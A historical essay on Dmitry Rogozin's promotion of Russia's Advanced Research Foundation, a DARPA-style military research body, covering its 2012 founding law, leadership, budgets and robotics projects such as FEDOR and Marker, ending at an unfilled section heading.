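# Dmitry Rogozin and the founding of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation for military technology

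## How Rogozin made the case for a Russian DARPA

The Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from the initials of its Russian name) is a Russian state foundation that pays for high-risk research with military uses. President Vladimir Putin signed the law creating it on 16 October 2012. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the defence industry, was its chief promoter and presented it as Russia's counterpart to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The FPI later financed robots, among other projects.

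The United States founded DARPA, a Department of Defense agency, in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RIA Novosti's *Russia May Set Up Defense Research Agency* (2012) reported that DARPA had only about 140 technical staff and no laboratories of its own, and that companies and universities did most of the research it funded. DARPA funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Its budget for 2011 was $3.1 billion, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia to create own DARPA for military innovation* (2010).

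### Rogozin's post and the industry he took over

Rogozin had chaired the international affairs committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, and then served as Russia's envoy to NATO. On 23 December 2011 he became deputy prime minister for the defence and space industries, a post he held until May 2018. He also chaired the Military-Industrial Commission, the state body that coordinates the defence ministry, the armed forces and the arms industry. The commission could draft laws and convene the ministries, but the defence ministry, then under Anatoly Serdyukov, was still responsible for buying weapons.

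Weapons deliveries were already a concern in May 2011, when Dmitry Medvedev, then president, warned military officials that slow tendering would endanger important orders, as it had the year before. The plan for 2010 had included more than 30 ballistic missiles, 28 fighter jets and three nuclear submarines, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2011).

The research system behind such weapons lost its central direction when the Soviet Union broke up. Altair's *FR tworzy fundusz badań obronnych* (2012), an article from a Polish aviation news agency, reports that nine ministries had run Soviet military research. A central council brought together about 200 leading scientists and designers, with 400 more experts in its specialist sections. A 150-person defence department in the Communist Party's Central Committee decided which programmes to start and how to fund them. After 1991 these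 directing bodies disappeared, but thousands of institutes and other units remained, usually short of money and often working on things nobody needed. Defence ministers set up new coordinating councils or committees in 1993, 1998, 2002 and 2008. A directorate for advanced research, dating from the same period, had little effect on new weapons. When the ministry began awarding competitive grants in 2008, the chosen teams on four programmes received 2 million roubles each, worth less than $100,000 at the time.

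*Фонд перспективных исследований в системе оборонных инноваций* (Klabukov, Kramnik and Lebedev, 2013), a study for the public council of Rogozin's own commission, argued that money was no longer the main problem by 2013. The state sector accounted for 72% of research spending and employed about 80% of researchers, yet no state body could set a technical task, work out how to meet it and see the work through to a result. Ministries collected topics and asked experts to rate them, so they supported science piecemeal and sometimes paid twice for the same work. The study also sorted Russia's arms technologies into three levels of competence. The top level included combat aircraft, submarines and air defence. The middle level, where Russia relied on foreign partners, included ground robots and light and medium drones, and the lowest included electronic components, composite materials and strike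 drones. The study is sympathetic to the FPI and thanks its general director for his help, but it agrees with the Polish account on the lack of coordination.

### From Medvedev's request to Putin's signature

The idea of a Russian DARPA was older than Rogozin's appointment. On 22 September 2010, fifteen months earlier, Medvedev told his modernisation commission that Russia had no efficient structure for breakthrough defence research. He wanted the defence ministry to create one on the American model, according to The Moscow Times' *US-Style Defense Research Agency in Offing*. Sergei Ivanov, a deputy prime minister, promised first proposals within a few months and said the money should reach "new players" as well as the Academy of Sciences. Igor Korotchenko, a Moscow arms-trade analyst, guessed that opening the agency would take six months to a year.

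Medvedev returned to the plan in his annual address to parliament on 30 November 2010. "We are creating a special structure", he said, in the translation on the page of Russian Defense Policy's blog post *GPV 2016-2025*. The Centre for Eastern Studies' *Speech by President Medvedev* (2010), an analysis from Warsaw, found no clear new proposals in the address, and this plan was already two months old.

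In 2011 two leading figures in the arms industry took up the cause: Yury Solomonov, general designer at the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, which develops ballistic missiles, and Vladimir Verba, head of the electronics concern Vega. This account comes from "Scientific Predator", an unsigned 2012 commentary that a user reposted in *Coming Soon*, a thread on the website Defence Forum India. "Scientific Predator" says the two men wanted a lobby of industry leaders able to "shout down" Serdyukov and his tight-fisted ministry. It offers no evidence for this motive, but the motive would help explain why the later bill placed the new body outside the ministry, although Medvedev had wanted the ministry to build it.

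In the first half of February 2012, Rogozin said that the Military-Industrial Commission would consider a bill for a fund like DARPA, according to a news digest from the Moscow university HSE (2012). On 15 February he told students at Bauman Moscow State Technical University that the legislation was ready and would soon go to parliament. He had been in office for less than eight weeks, which suggests that some of the groundwork was done before he arrived. That month he also told the Federation Council, parliament's upper house, that the body would be small, that it would have enough authority to bypass the usual bureaucracy on complicated projects, and that the government, not the defence ministry, would supervise it.

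By the beginning of April the commission had finished its draft and Putin, still prime minister, was reviewing it. Putin returned to the presidency in May and had submitted the bill to parliament by 21 June. The Duma passed it in first reading in July and gave it final approval on 28 September, and the Federation Council approved it on 10 October. Putin signed it on 16 October, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012). The same dispatch wrongly reported that the fund would replace the commission Rogozin headed. The commission continued, and in April 2013 The Moscow Times (2013) described the FPI as working under it.

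Medvedev, not Rogozin, had asked for the FPI and named its model, but more than a year later no bill had reached parliament. Under Rogozin, the commission produced a draft that took the project away from the defence ministry, and he argued for it in public until it became law, less than ten months after his appointment. The Moscow Times' *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013) accordingly wrote that he had "pushed the idea", which is more accurate than the paper's later description of the FPI as his "brainchild" in *Military Research Foundation to Receive $100M in 2014* (2014), which gives him too much credit.

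### His arguments

Rogozin's broadest argument was that Russia had fallen behind. Presenting the bill to the Duma in July, he said the foundation's "sole purpose" was to close a gap with the West in advanced research after "20 years of stagnation" in Russian military science and industry. DefenseMirror's *Russia's New Defense Research Agency To Pursue High Risk R&D Projects* lists the fields he had in mind: drones, automated systems, new materials, electronics and hypersonic flight. He warned that other countries could upset the strategic balance if they adopted such technologies first.

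Yet in the spring he had told the magazine *National Defense* that Russia should give up the idea of "catching up and overtaking" and aim for superiority rather than parity. He said planners should ask what armies would have in 30 years and head straight for it, to "cut the corner". RIA Novosti's *Russian Arms Makers Must Lead Says Deputy PM* (2012) summarises the interview.

The two positions are compatible if Russia can jump the gap. Klabukov and colleagues, who use the same expression about cutting corners, set out the reasoning more fully. In established weapons, the leaders get less and less for their money. Each new generation of combat aircraft, for example, costs roughly ten times as much as the last. In technologies that industry has yet to adopt widely, a country that starts late has not yet lost. A follower can borrow selectively in the old fields, concentrate on the new ones,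 and avoid repeating every step that the leaders took. But Rogozin's list of priorities in the same spring interview began with electronics, followed by metals, armour, special chemistry and ammunition. Other weapons depend on these, and it is hard to see how a country could skip them.

He also argued that somebody had to pay for research that might fail. RIA Novosti's *Russia to Take on 'High Risk' Defense Research Projects* (2012) reported him saying in St Petersburg on 21 June that the foundation would take on "all high-risk and fundamental research projects in the military-industrial complex". Klabukov and colleagues show why the ordinary channels served such work badly. State competitions usually ran in a single stage: a small group wrote the terms, and applicants had a month to respond. Only organisations could hold state contracts, with one research fund as the exception. No institution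 reliably developed an invention from a single experimental device into a technology that a factory could reproduce. Klabukov and colleagues also argue that Russia needed risky research because it could not accept the danger of a sudden shift in the military balance when someone else's new technology arrived.

Rogozin sounded less patient in an interview with the government newspaper *Rossiiskaya Gazeta* later in 2012. He said so many breakthrough projects were "gathering dust" that carrying out a small part of them would bring a revolutionary leap, and he hoped for breakthroughs in key areas in as little as three years. These claims fit poorly with two decades of stagnation and a 30-year horizon. If the ideas already existed, Russia lacked people to select and develop them, and a fund for fundamental research would solve only part of the problem.

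According to the reposted commentary, Rogozin told legislators that they were giving birth to a "scientific and technological predator" that should monitor all advanced research and development. He had used the predator image by 20 April 2012. That week Golts (2012), in *The Miracle-Industrial Complex*, a column in The Moscow Times, quoted him as wanting "something of a research predator that would hunt among university research centers" for groundbreaking proposals with defence uses.

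The April wording suggests that the predator was a talent scout going round universities rather than a scheme for watching or raiding foreign science. The version for legislators is broad enough to cover research at home and abroad. The foundation was also to warn the government where Russian technology lagged or depended on other powers. In June 2013 Rogozin reversed the image in a lecture to trainees of the ruling United Russia party, telling them that Russia lived "in a forest full of predators" (Nechepurenko, 2013, *Russia Beefs Up Arms in Face of New Threats*).

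### The DARPA comparison and the charge of miracle-hunting

The comparison with DARPA was reasonable as a description of method, since Rogozin proposed a small staff that would choose risky projects and hand them to outside teams. But he also promised things that were not close to DARPA's work. He said at Bauman University that the new body would help to streamline arms procurement, and by April its task was to create weapons that outperformed foreign ones. The reposted commentary objected that DARPA demonstrates a technology or a physical effect and leaves finished products to others. Somebody in Russia would still have to turn a successful demonstration into a weapon, and the commentary called the state of defence research and development there "lamentable".

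The commentary also objected that the foundation would sit outside the defence ministry, whereas DARPA is part of the Pentagon, its customer. The foundation would have to persuade Serdyukov's officials that they needed what it had found, and it would be little more than a discussion society until it won broad powers of its own. Klabukov and colleagues saw the same separation as a strength, because it let the FPI ignore departmental habits. Their precedent was the Soviet special committee that ran the atomic bomb project after 1945, with direct access to the country's leadership, along with similar committees for radar and rockets. Those committees may be a better guide to the FPI's design than DARPA is, but they could concentrate a whole state's resources on one task, and nobody was offering the FPI that power.

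DARPA also depends on its surroundings, a point that Alexander Golts, deputy editor of the online newspaper *Yezhednevny Zhurnal*, had raised against Medvedev's version of the plan. In *Trickle-Down Modernization* (2010), he called the agency an administrative "silver bullet" and argued that American breakthroughs came from private companies, from the bottom up. He overstated the contrast, since DARPA funded ARPANET. But DARPA can work without its own laboratories only because capable companies and universities compete for its contracts, and in Russia, Golts wrote, a "thick brick wall" separated military firms from civilian ones. Three years later, Klabukov and colleagues conceded that foreign counterparts worked within an existing infrastructure, while the FPI would have to form one around itself.

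In a column on 23 April 2012, three days after Rogozin's announcement, Golts wrote that Russia's leaders were again hoping for "miracle weapons" and for a Russian Einstein who would carry the country past its rivals in one leap. In a newspaper article that February, during his election campaign, Putin had foreseen beam, geophysical, wave, genetic and psychophysical weapons, and Serdyukov had since promised a programme to develop them by the end of the year. Meanwhile, the defence ministry was cutting orders by 25 billion roubles ($849 million) because manufacturers had failed to complete earlier ones. Golts doubted that the industry could mass-produce even Soviet designs.

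The charge is only partly fair to Rogozin. Ammunition and electronics are very different from psychophysical weapons, and the need to repair factories doesn't make a research fund a worse idea. But his hope of breakthroughs within three years is very much what Golts was mocking.

Golts's harder objection in the column was that a Russian DARPA would need independent specialists who could tell a bold theory from pseudo-science. He expected servile officials instead, along with dozens of imitators of Viktor Petrik, an inventor he treated as a byword for quackery. Rogozin's figures did little to answer this objection. In the summer, Rogozin told legislators that the foundation already had 150 promising programmes in its portfolio, although it had no director, scientific council or settled budget. The commentary questioned whether these were projects or only general lines of research. In April,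 Altair had given 150 as the number of smaller programmes the planned budget would support, so Rogozin's figure may have been an estimate of capacity made before anyone had chosen a project.

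## How the foundation was governed, funded and staffed

### The law of October 2012

When Rogozin spoke of 150 programmes in the summer of 2012, the FPI did not yet legally exist. The act that Putin signed that October tasked it with promoting high-risk research for defence and state security that could produce fundamentally new results. Besides weapons, the act covered "special" products, which in Russian usage means equipment for the security services, and technology with both military and civilian uses. Rogozin said the Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB) would benefit as well as the armed forces, the state news agency TASS reported in January 2013.

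Siberian Federal University's *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), a summary of the act, lists the FPI's main functions. The foundation was to develop a scientific understanding of possible threats to the country, their causes and how to remove them. It was to decide which lines of risky research to pursue, then search for ideas and designs, commission work on them and test them. Finally, it was to develop each idea until theory or experiment showed that practical use was possible and worthwhile, a stage short of a finished weapon.

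The FPI was set up as a non-profit organisation, according to Russian Aviation's *Vladimir Putin signed the law on establishing the Foundation for Perspective Studies* (2012). Unlike DARPA, it sat outside its country's defence ministry. Israel's MAFAT, India's DRDO and France's DGA, which Klabukov and colleagues also examined, are all part of their countries' defence ministries.

The state owns whatever the FPI's projects produce. JD Supra's *CIS Legal Update* (2013), a note for lawyers, says the FPI could transfer the rights to federal ministries and agencies, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, bodies chosen by Rosatom, and various sectors of the economy. The government had to approve the procedure for these transfers. A university team could gain money and a reputation from the FPI, but it would not own the results. The note calls the law only a first step, since it left most working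 rules to later government decisions and to the FPI's own board.

### From proposal to handover

Anyone could propose a project, and proposals came from both companies and members of the public. By January 2014 the FPI had received 1,000 proposals, according to The Moscow Times' *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart*, or 1,100, according to RIA Novosti's *Russian Military Research Agency to Get $100M in 2014* (2014). Both reported 12 projects under way, so roughly one proposal in 90 had succeeded. The board of trustees approved the programme of projects.

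Rogozin planned for task forces with university staff to spend three to five years finding out whether an idea could work. If it did, the task force would have a demonstration or a body of calculations, and the FPI could transfer the rights to a ministry or a manufacturer.

A project could easily stall after its demonstration. Before production, engineers had to design and test a version that a factory could build and soldiers could use, which is usually slower and more expensive than the research. The FPI's functions under the 2012 law did not include this development work or oblige the defence ministry to pay for it. The ministry had not chosen the project and might have had other plans for its money.

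Even with a willing customer, the FPI would have had trouble getting its results into production. Golts told The Moscow Times in 2013 that most Russian plants had equipment far too outdated to make new high-tech products, and that secrecy would probably keep dual-use inventions out of civilian use. *Innovation Policies of Russia* (Gupta, Shipp and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Director of National Intelligence, found a similar gap between research and production in civilian science. Most research money went to public institutes with few links to universities or business, and bringing results to market was one of the weakest parts of the system. The study was not about the FPI, and defence plants at least had a state customer, but the FPI relied on the same economy to use its results.

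One remedy is to involve the customer and the manufacturer from the start. The FPI did this with Vityaz, an uncrewed underwater vehicle it developed with the defence ministry and the Rubin Design Bureau, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) by CNA, an American research organisation. Vityaz reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench on 8 May 2020. The record dive was a successful demonstration with the right partners, but it did not amount to adoption by the navy.

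The FPI has since begun to pay for the missing stage itself. In September 2026 it announced a discussion, at a microelectronics forum, of new support rules that include money for development work and for quick experiments lasting up to a year. The rules also revise how contractors are paid in advance from a project's first day. Rogozin had promised a way round the usual bureaucracy fourteen years earlier, but the notice, Деловая Россия's *Фонд перспективных исследований проведет два круглых стола на форуме «Микроэлектроника 2026»* (2026), lists problems that contractors still typically meet: moving money from one cost heading to another, changing or widening the technical task, suspending and restarting work, and buying supplies without public disclosure.

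### The trustees and the director

The board of trustees had 15 seats: seven for government representatives, seven for the president's representatives and one for the general director. Putin filled the 14 government and presidential seats in January 2013. The board met on 21 January, and three days later Rogozin announced on Facebook that he was its chairman, as Interfax's *Rogozin says he became head of supervisory board* reported.

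The chairmanship gave Rogozin influence over how the FPI was run. The board approved projects, wrote the foundation's internal rules, appointed its senior managers and proposed a general director to the president. But Putin appointed the trustees and had the final say on the director, so Rogozin's authority depended on Putin's support.

Soon after the board's first meeting, Putin chose Andrei Grigoriev, a retired lieutenant general, as director. Rogozin said that finding him had been very difficult because the job required someone with broad technical knowledge who was also "a fireball who has a sense for the newest". Rogozin credited Grigoriev with some success in creating weapons prototypes, but Golts had heard nothing noteworthy about him.

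JD Supra adds that Grigoriev was a member of the Military-Industrial Commission, which Rogozin headed. The FPI's chairman and director thus both came from the commission that coordinated the existing arms industry. This probably helped the FPI get the government's attention, but it also weakens the argument that a separate foundation would be free of departmental habits.

After leaving the government, Rogozin became head of Roscosmos, the state space corporation, on 24 May 2018. Yuri Borisov, a former deputy defence minister, replaced him as the deputy prime minister in charge of the weapons industries. In July 2022 Putin moved Borisov to Roscosmos, where he again replaced Rogozin, according to Euronews' *Russia has a new space chief* (2022). It is uncertain who chaired the FPI's board after 2018. Borisov's government post made him the obvious choice, but the president appointed the chair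 and the seat did not come with the post. Grigoriev seems to have outlasted both men. Reference listings in 2026 still named him as director, although such entries can be years out of date.

### Staff, projects and early priorities

In 2012 and early 2013, officials expected the foundation to have about 100 employees and 150 projects. By January 2014 it had 30 employees and 12 projects. At a meeting on precision weapons in Tula that month, Putin urged its managers to recruit faster, choose ambitious but realistic projects and avoid "sand castles".

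The shortage of staff was a failing, but having fewer projects than planned may have been an improvement. With 100 people and 150 projects, each employee would have had to look after one and a half risky research programmes, whereas the actual FPI had two or three people for every project. Fewer projects also left more money for each. If the FPI had divided its 2014 budget of 3.3 billion roubles evenly, 12 projects would have received 275 million each ($8 million) and 150 projects only 22 million. A typical project needs enough money to build and test something, and Russia had already tried giving out many small grants in 2008.

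Staff numbers did recover. The same undated listings that name Grigoriev give the FPI 240 employees, well above the original plan.

In January 2013 TASS reported that the FPI would finance and direct work on robotics, new materials, microelectronics and hypersonic flight. A year later the emphasis had moved towards the individual soldier. Grigoriev had said in October 2013 that one priority project would build advanced medical technology into soldiers' battle gear, and The Moscow Times reported that the FPI was also working on armoured exoskeletons, drones and autonomous robots.

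The newspaper also mentioned a space plane that would take off from the back of the giant Antonov-225 Mriya transport aircraft and reach orbit by 2020. The idea came from a report by the Military-Industrial Commission's public council and was a possible breakthrough rather than one of the 12 projects. It was a strange choice for a country worried about technological dependence, because the only completed Mriya belonged to a Ukrainian company.

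The first project due to become operational was a "social network of experts" for the early prevention of emergencies, which the FPI planned to begin testing in May 2014. The FPI released no details, but the network would have suited its duty to forecast threats, and such software is far quicker to produce than a hypersonic engine.

The FPI continued to work on electronics, which Rogozin had put first in the spring of 2012. By September 2026 it had a centre for advanced electronics under Alexei Zablotsky, with projects in microchips, optoelectronics, power electronics and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in chip design.

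### How much money it had

All of the FPI's money came from sums already planned in the State Armament Programme, Russia's multi-year plan for developing and buying weapons. The foundation was not part of the defence ministry, but the same programme paid for the ministry's new equipment.

Reports agree that the FPI was to receive 3.3 billion roubles ($100 million) in 2014, but they differ on its 2013 budget. The Moscow Times put the 2013 figure at 2.3 billion, which would make the 2014 budget a 43% increase. RIA Novosti quoted the FPI's spokesman as saying that the budget had fallen by 12.5%, which implies about 3.8 billion in 2013. He said the FPI had needed more money while it was setting up.

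The lower figure is easier to believe. Soon after Grigoriev's appointment, The Moscow Times reported a budget of just 150 million roubles for 2013, while the FPI looked for an office and staff. Rogozin expected the budget to grow to at least 3 billion a year as research picked up. That plan is consistent with a rise from 2.3 billion to 3.3 billion, but not with a start at 3.8 billion. Setup costs can hardly explain the higher figure, because the FPI had only 30 employees a year later.

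Funding most likely rose in 2014, from an allotment of 2.3 billion that had replaced the initial 150 million. The spokesman may have been comparing the 2014 budget with an earlier, larger plan for that year, which would explain why he described a "cut". But RIA Novosti reported a year-on-year fall and gave a reason for it, so a simple mistake does not fully explain the discrepancy.

On either reading, the FPI was tiny compared with DARPA, its model. The same reports put DARPA's annual budget at $2.8 billion or close to $3 billion, nearly 30 times as much. The FPI's budget was about a fifth of one per cent of Russia's planned military spending for 2014, which was 1.5 trillion roubles. The spokesman said the funds were "quite enough", which may have been true for 12 projects and 30 people. DARPA's budget has since grown to $4.3 billion for 2026. The FPI's recent totals are harder to establish,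 so the 2014 ratio can't be assumed to hold today.

### Golts and Korotchenko on specialists and planning

In 2013 Golts repeated his earlier warning that Russia lacked experts who could identify promising ideas. Igor Korotchenko, the arms-trade analyst, agreed in January 2014. He edited *National Defense*, the magazine in which Rogozin had set out his plans. Korotchenko thought the FPI was a promising idea based on the best Western practice, but that the lack of qualified specialists did more harm than the lack of money.

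Rogozin turned to the universities to staff the task forces. He had some grounds for confidence. Gupta and colleagues found that Russia produced proportionally more scientists and engineers than most developed countries, although large numbers had emigrated over the previous two decades. The universities could supply people to carry out research more easily than people to choose which research to do. Choosing requires a wide knowledge of what others have tried and the independence to reject a general's favourite project, and a recruitment drive would not produce either quickly.

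Korotchenko also complained that most of the projects the FPI had received were based on past research rather than new ideas. Rogozin had wanted to revive neglected projects, so he might have considered these old proposals an asset.

Korotchenko said that the FPI should plan 10 to 20 years ahead, as DARPA did, but that Russia had no culture of strategic planning and looked only three to five years ahead. Rogozin's task forces were also to last three to five years. That alone is weak evidence of short-term planning, since DARPA's own programmes often run for only a few years. Short projects can serve a distant goal, but the difficulty is that somebody has to set that goal first.

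Later evidence is mixed. In March 2018 the FPI announced that it had prepared proposals on AI standards for the defence ministry, with four lines of development: image recognition, speech recognition, the management of autonomous systems, and support for weapons maintenance and supply. So the FPI had gained enough expertise to advise the ministry it once had to win over, and by 2020 CNA considered it a significant organisation in Russian AI, especially military AI. But image and speech recognition were among the busiest fields of AI research worldwide by 2018, so choosing them took little foresight. The list is better evidence of competence than of the early judgement Korotchenko wanted.

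The supply of specialists has meanwhile come under new strain. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, a leading technical university with close ties to the defence industry, is losing researchers and international contacts because of the war in Ukraine and sanctions, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026). The institute is now indispensable at home, so defence work may keep some of its scientists in Russia, but they will find it harder to learn from colleagues abroad which new ideas are worth pursuing.

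## The robotics projects and how much autonomy they were meant to have

By 2018 the FPI was advising the defence ministry on autonomous systems, but the robots it had helped to develop still depended heavily on human operators. In a radio interview in October 2015, Igor Denisov, one of its deputy directors, counted three kinds of system as robots: remotely controlled platforms, systems that make decisions automatically, and systems that make decisions without full knowledge of their surroundings. He said an ideal robot would be fully autonomous and think like a person, but hardly any military system then fitted that description. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a survey for the US Army, lists Denisov's definition alongside several others from Russian dictionaries and military journals.

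Denisov's scale measures how much a machine decides for itself, whatever the decisions are about. A vehicle that steers itself round a boulder but leaves its machine gun to an operator is semi-autonomous. Russian planners seem to have expected such mixtures. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), an analysis from an Estonian defence institute, found that they had never fixed precisely what degree of autonomy they wanted, and that they expected movement, awareness of the surroundings and the use of weapons to reach different levels.

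Two Russian military analysts, P. A. Dulnev and V. V. Korablin, wrote in 2019 that only a human working by remote control could decide to open fire. According to Thomas's summary of their article, this was the practice at the time, and the question of when a robot should fire was still unresolved.

### The soldier of the future and the avatar

On 7 August 2013 the FPI's trustees approved a three-year programme of eight projects. The most ambitious was the "soldier of the future", according to The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013). The Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow research centre best known for nuclear physics, was to develop it for use after 2020. An FPI representative said the project would take the human as far as possible from enemy fire and give him "control of the robotic devices fighting for him", rather than create a "fully equipped cyborg". The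 robots at the front would therefore be remotely controlled.

The Moscow Times reported that about 170 million roubles ($5.2 million) of the FPI's 2.3 billion for that year went to robot warriors. That is roughly 7%, less than an equal one-eighth share. The money could pay for early research but not for a family of fighting machines. It is unclear what became of the Kurchatov work. In June 2015 the FPI's director, Andrei Grigoriev, announced that the foundation had completed an interface for controlling robots by thought, which would have suited the same plan.

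On 26 January 2014, Rogozin told the television channel NTV that a far larger sum, 3 billion roubles ($87 million), would go to avatar robots that year, according to The Moscow Times' *Government Funds Program for Creating Robot Avatars* (2014). Avatar robots are human-shaped machines that copy an operator's movements.

Three billion roubles is very hard to believe as the cost of the avatar project alone. It would have taken 91% of the FPI's 2014 budget of 3.3 billion, leaving 300 million for eleven other projects, the staff and everything else. It would also have been nearly 18 times what the FPI had set aside for robot warriors the year before. Rogozin also said in March that development of the human-shaped platform was only about to begin.

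The announced 3 billion is probably not what the project cost. Rogozin, or the journalists who reported him, most likely gave the FPI's approximate total budget as the cost of its most eye-catching project. He had earlier predicted that the budget would reach at least 3 billion a year. The newspaper attributed the money to the government rather than to the foundation, so other parts of the government may have contributed, but that alone would not explain the jump from 170 million.

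Rogozin described the machine in an interview with *Rossiiskaya Gazeta* that March. The operator would wear a suit that transmitted his movements to the robot. The robot would send back the resistance its hands met, so that he could judge how tightly to grip, and a three-dimensional vision system would show him its surroundings. In a 2015 field trial, it would have to cross an obstacle zone, use various tools and drive a car. Alexandrova's *Russia creating combatant androids of Avatar type*, a report for the state news agency, also gives his reason for choosing a human shape, which was that single-purpose robots are expensive, whereas a human-shaped robot could use the tools, vehicles and weapons that people already have.

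Rogozin came close to identifying a difficulty with this plan when he complained that most military robots were in essence no different from the "teletanks" of the 1930s and 1940s, which the Red Army drove by remote control. Each robot needed its own team of people, which he considered outdated. Alexandrova explained that the aim was for one person to operate several robots. An avatar may be much more dexterous than a teletank, but it occupies its operator completely, so a person in a control suit can hardly operate several at once.

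### FEDOR on the ground and in orbit

The avatar became the humanoid robot FEDOR, which the FPI developed with the company Android Technics for Russia's Emergencies Ministry. Work began in 2014 under a project named Rescuer, according to TASS's *Russia stakes on intelligent weapons — deputy PM* (2016). The ministry wanted the robot for rescue work, although the state news agency was writing about a "combat android".

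Grigoriev's account in June 2015 was closer to the rescue version. He said the robot was for "extremely dangerous conditions" and that a human would control it from a safe place. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (2015) reported his promise that it would run and complete an obstacle course by the end of the year. An earlier video had shown it driving an all-terrain vehicle jerkily round a course while Putin watched. The promise that it would run was probably too optimistic, since FEDOR's later specifications give a walking speed of 4 km/h and one hour of continuous operation. The finished robot was 182 centimetres tall and weighed 106 kilograms.

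In December 2015 Putin created a national centre for robotics by decree, and it took over coordination of the project. By October 2016 the robot had been renamed FEDOR, short for the English "Final Experimental Demonstration Object Research", which also resembles the Russian name Fyodor. The developers planned to add voice control. This would have made FEDOR somewhat more autonomous than a purely remote-controlled robot, because a robot told to "pick up the drill" has to plan its own movements.

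FEDOR became famous for shooting. In April 2017 Rogozin published a clip of it firing two guns at a target board. He wrote that Russia was "not creating a Terminator" but artificial intelligence with practical uses in many fields, but he also posted the clip with a message about "Russian fighting robots". Sulleyman (2017), in *Robot being trained to shoot guns is ‘not a Terminator’*, reports that the developers said shooting improved the robot's motor skills and decision-making. FEDOR had also learned to use keys, screw in light bulbs and drive a car.

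The clip was decent evidence that FEDOR could hold, point and fire a gun, but not that it could choose a target. It was shooting at a board on a range, so there was nothing to choose, and an operator could have guided every movement. Publicity from the video also led one parts supplier to stop working with the project.

Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military robotics at CNA, took a calmer view of the videos. In a comment republished by the American Foreign Policy Council, he called FEDOR a proof of concept for hard jobs in space and other hazardous places, with both civilian and military uses. He thought its makers had implied a role in space from the beginning, but the early announcements were mainly about rescue and combat. By October 2016, Rogozin was saying that androids would pilot Russia's planned Federation spacecraft in 2021.

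FEDOR reached space earlier, on a different craft. Roscosmos, which Rogozin headed by then, launched the robot on 22 August 2019 aboard the uncrewed Soyuz MS-14. The first attempt to dock with the International Space Station failed two days later because of a fault in the station's rendezvous equipment. The capsule docked at a different port on 27 August. On 30 August FEDOR joined plug connectors in weightlessness to rehearse repairing cables outside the station, and on 6 September it landed in Kazakhstan.

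Five days later Yevgeny Dudorov, the head of Android Technics, said that FEDOR could not replace astronauts on spacewalks. Legs are of little use in orbit, and connecting plugs inside a station, the useful skill tested on the flight, is much easier than working outside. The project never produced a combat robot. FEDOR copied an operator and could do some actions alone, which puts it closer to remote control than to full autonomy.

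### Robots under the sea

In the same NTV appearance where he announced 3 billion roubles for avatars, Rogozin said that the FPI was working on "robotic underwater cities" to explore the Arctic shelf. In October 2014 Vitaly Davydov, a deputy director of the FPI and the chairman of its scientific and technical board, said the foundation was working on undersea robots and autonomous devices that could guard oil and gas installations, but was "not designing robotic sharks". The machines would detect and track a potential enemy and, if necessary, destroy it. Some might sit on the seabed and others on special submersibles.

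Interfax's *Combat robots to protect Russian oil and gas infrastructure in Arctic* (2014) also reports Davydov's comment that the FPI had so far concentrated more on extracting minerals than on defence. He did not name a builder or give a price or delivery date for the robots, nor did he say who would decide that an intruder had to be destroyed. A robot that found and destroyed intruders on its own would be an autonomous weapon, but an operator ashore might have kept the decision to destroy them.

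Undersea vehicles need some autonomy whether or not they carry weapons. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater and sound carries little data, so an operator cannot steer a distant vehicle as he would a drone. The FPI later developed vehicles that used autonomy for navigation. Sarma was to travel by itself along the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane off Russia's Arctic coast. The defence ministry said that Vityaz, the Mariana Trench vehicle, had on-board AI for navigation and for solving problems independently. Bendett described both vehicles in a briefing that CNAS, a Washington research institute, published as *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020).

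The dive showed that Vityaz could survive and work at great depth. The ministry's description is less clear about how much its software decided on the way down. Neither vehicle demonstrated the armed guard duty Davydov had outlined in 2014.

### Nerekhta and Marker

The FPI worked with two armed land vehicles. One, Nerekhta, is a light tracked platform from the Degtyarev weapons plant in Kovrov, east of Moscow. Thomas reports that it came in three versions: one for fire support with a 12.7 mm or 7.62 mm machine gun, one for reconnaissance with a module for the artillery, and one for transport. An operator controlled the gun remotely.

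The FPI mainly used Nerekhta for experiments. According to Bendett, it tested AI and cooperation with drones on the vehicle in 2014. Those trials show that the FPI helped develop Nerekhta's possible autonomy, but they do not prove that it paid for the basic vehicle. In 2019 Russian ground-force analysts listed Nerekhta alongside Uran-9, Soratnik, Vikhr and Platforma-M as the country's new strike robots, which indicates that it was still of military interest, though not that units had received it.

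Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle, was much more clearly the FPI's own project. In 2020, Bendett called it the foundation's flagship project. Android Technics, which had built FEDOR, also built Marker. The FPI used it to test machine vision, autonomous driving and positioning, precise gun drives, and work in groups with soldiers, drones and other ground vehicles. Marker was also meant to carry its own reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions, which are small flying bombs that circle until they attack.

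According to Bendett, Marker was meant to become "fully autonomous" in the near future. Under the plan, however, an operator would still designate the target. Marker would then choose its route, avoid obstacles, and select and use the most suitable weapon. This would give it a great deal of autonomy in how it moved and attacked, but it would remain semi-autonomous unless its software also chose whom to attack.

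*Российский боевой робот «Маркер» научили стрелять точнее и быстрее человека* (Petrova, August 2023), a report in the Russian magazine *Profil*, described trials of the FPI's Marker vehicle with a gun and grenade launcher module. Marker could hit targets considerably faster and more accurately than a person. The result is plausible, since a stabilised mount does not tremble or tire, but it does not establish autonomy, because a machine can aim well even when an operator selects its targets. By then Marker had also been to Ukraine, where conditions were very different from those on a range.

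Rogozin wanted one operator to control many robots, and another Russian system, Unikum, shows that this did not require autonomous weapons. Thomas reports that Unikum can control ten robots at once. It assigns their roles, sends them to good positions and searches for targets, while a human remains responsible for attacking any targets found.

### What Rogozin said about machines that kill

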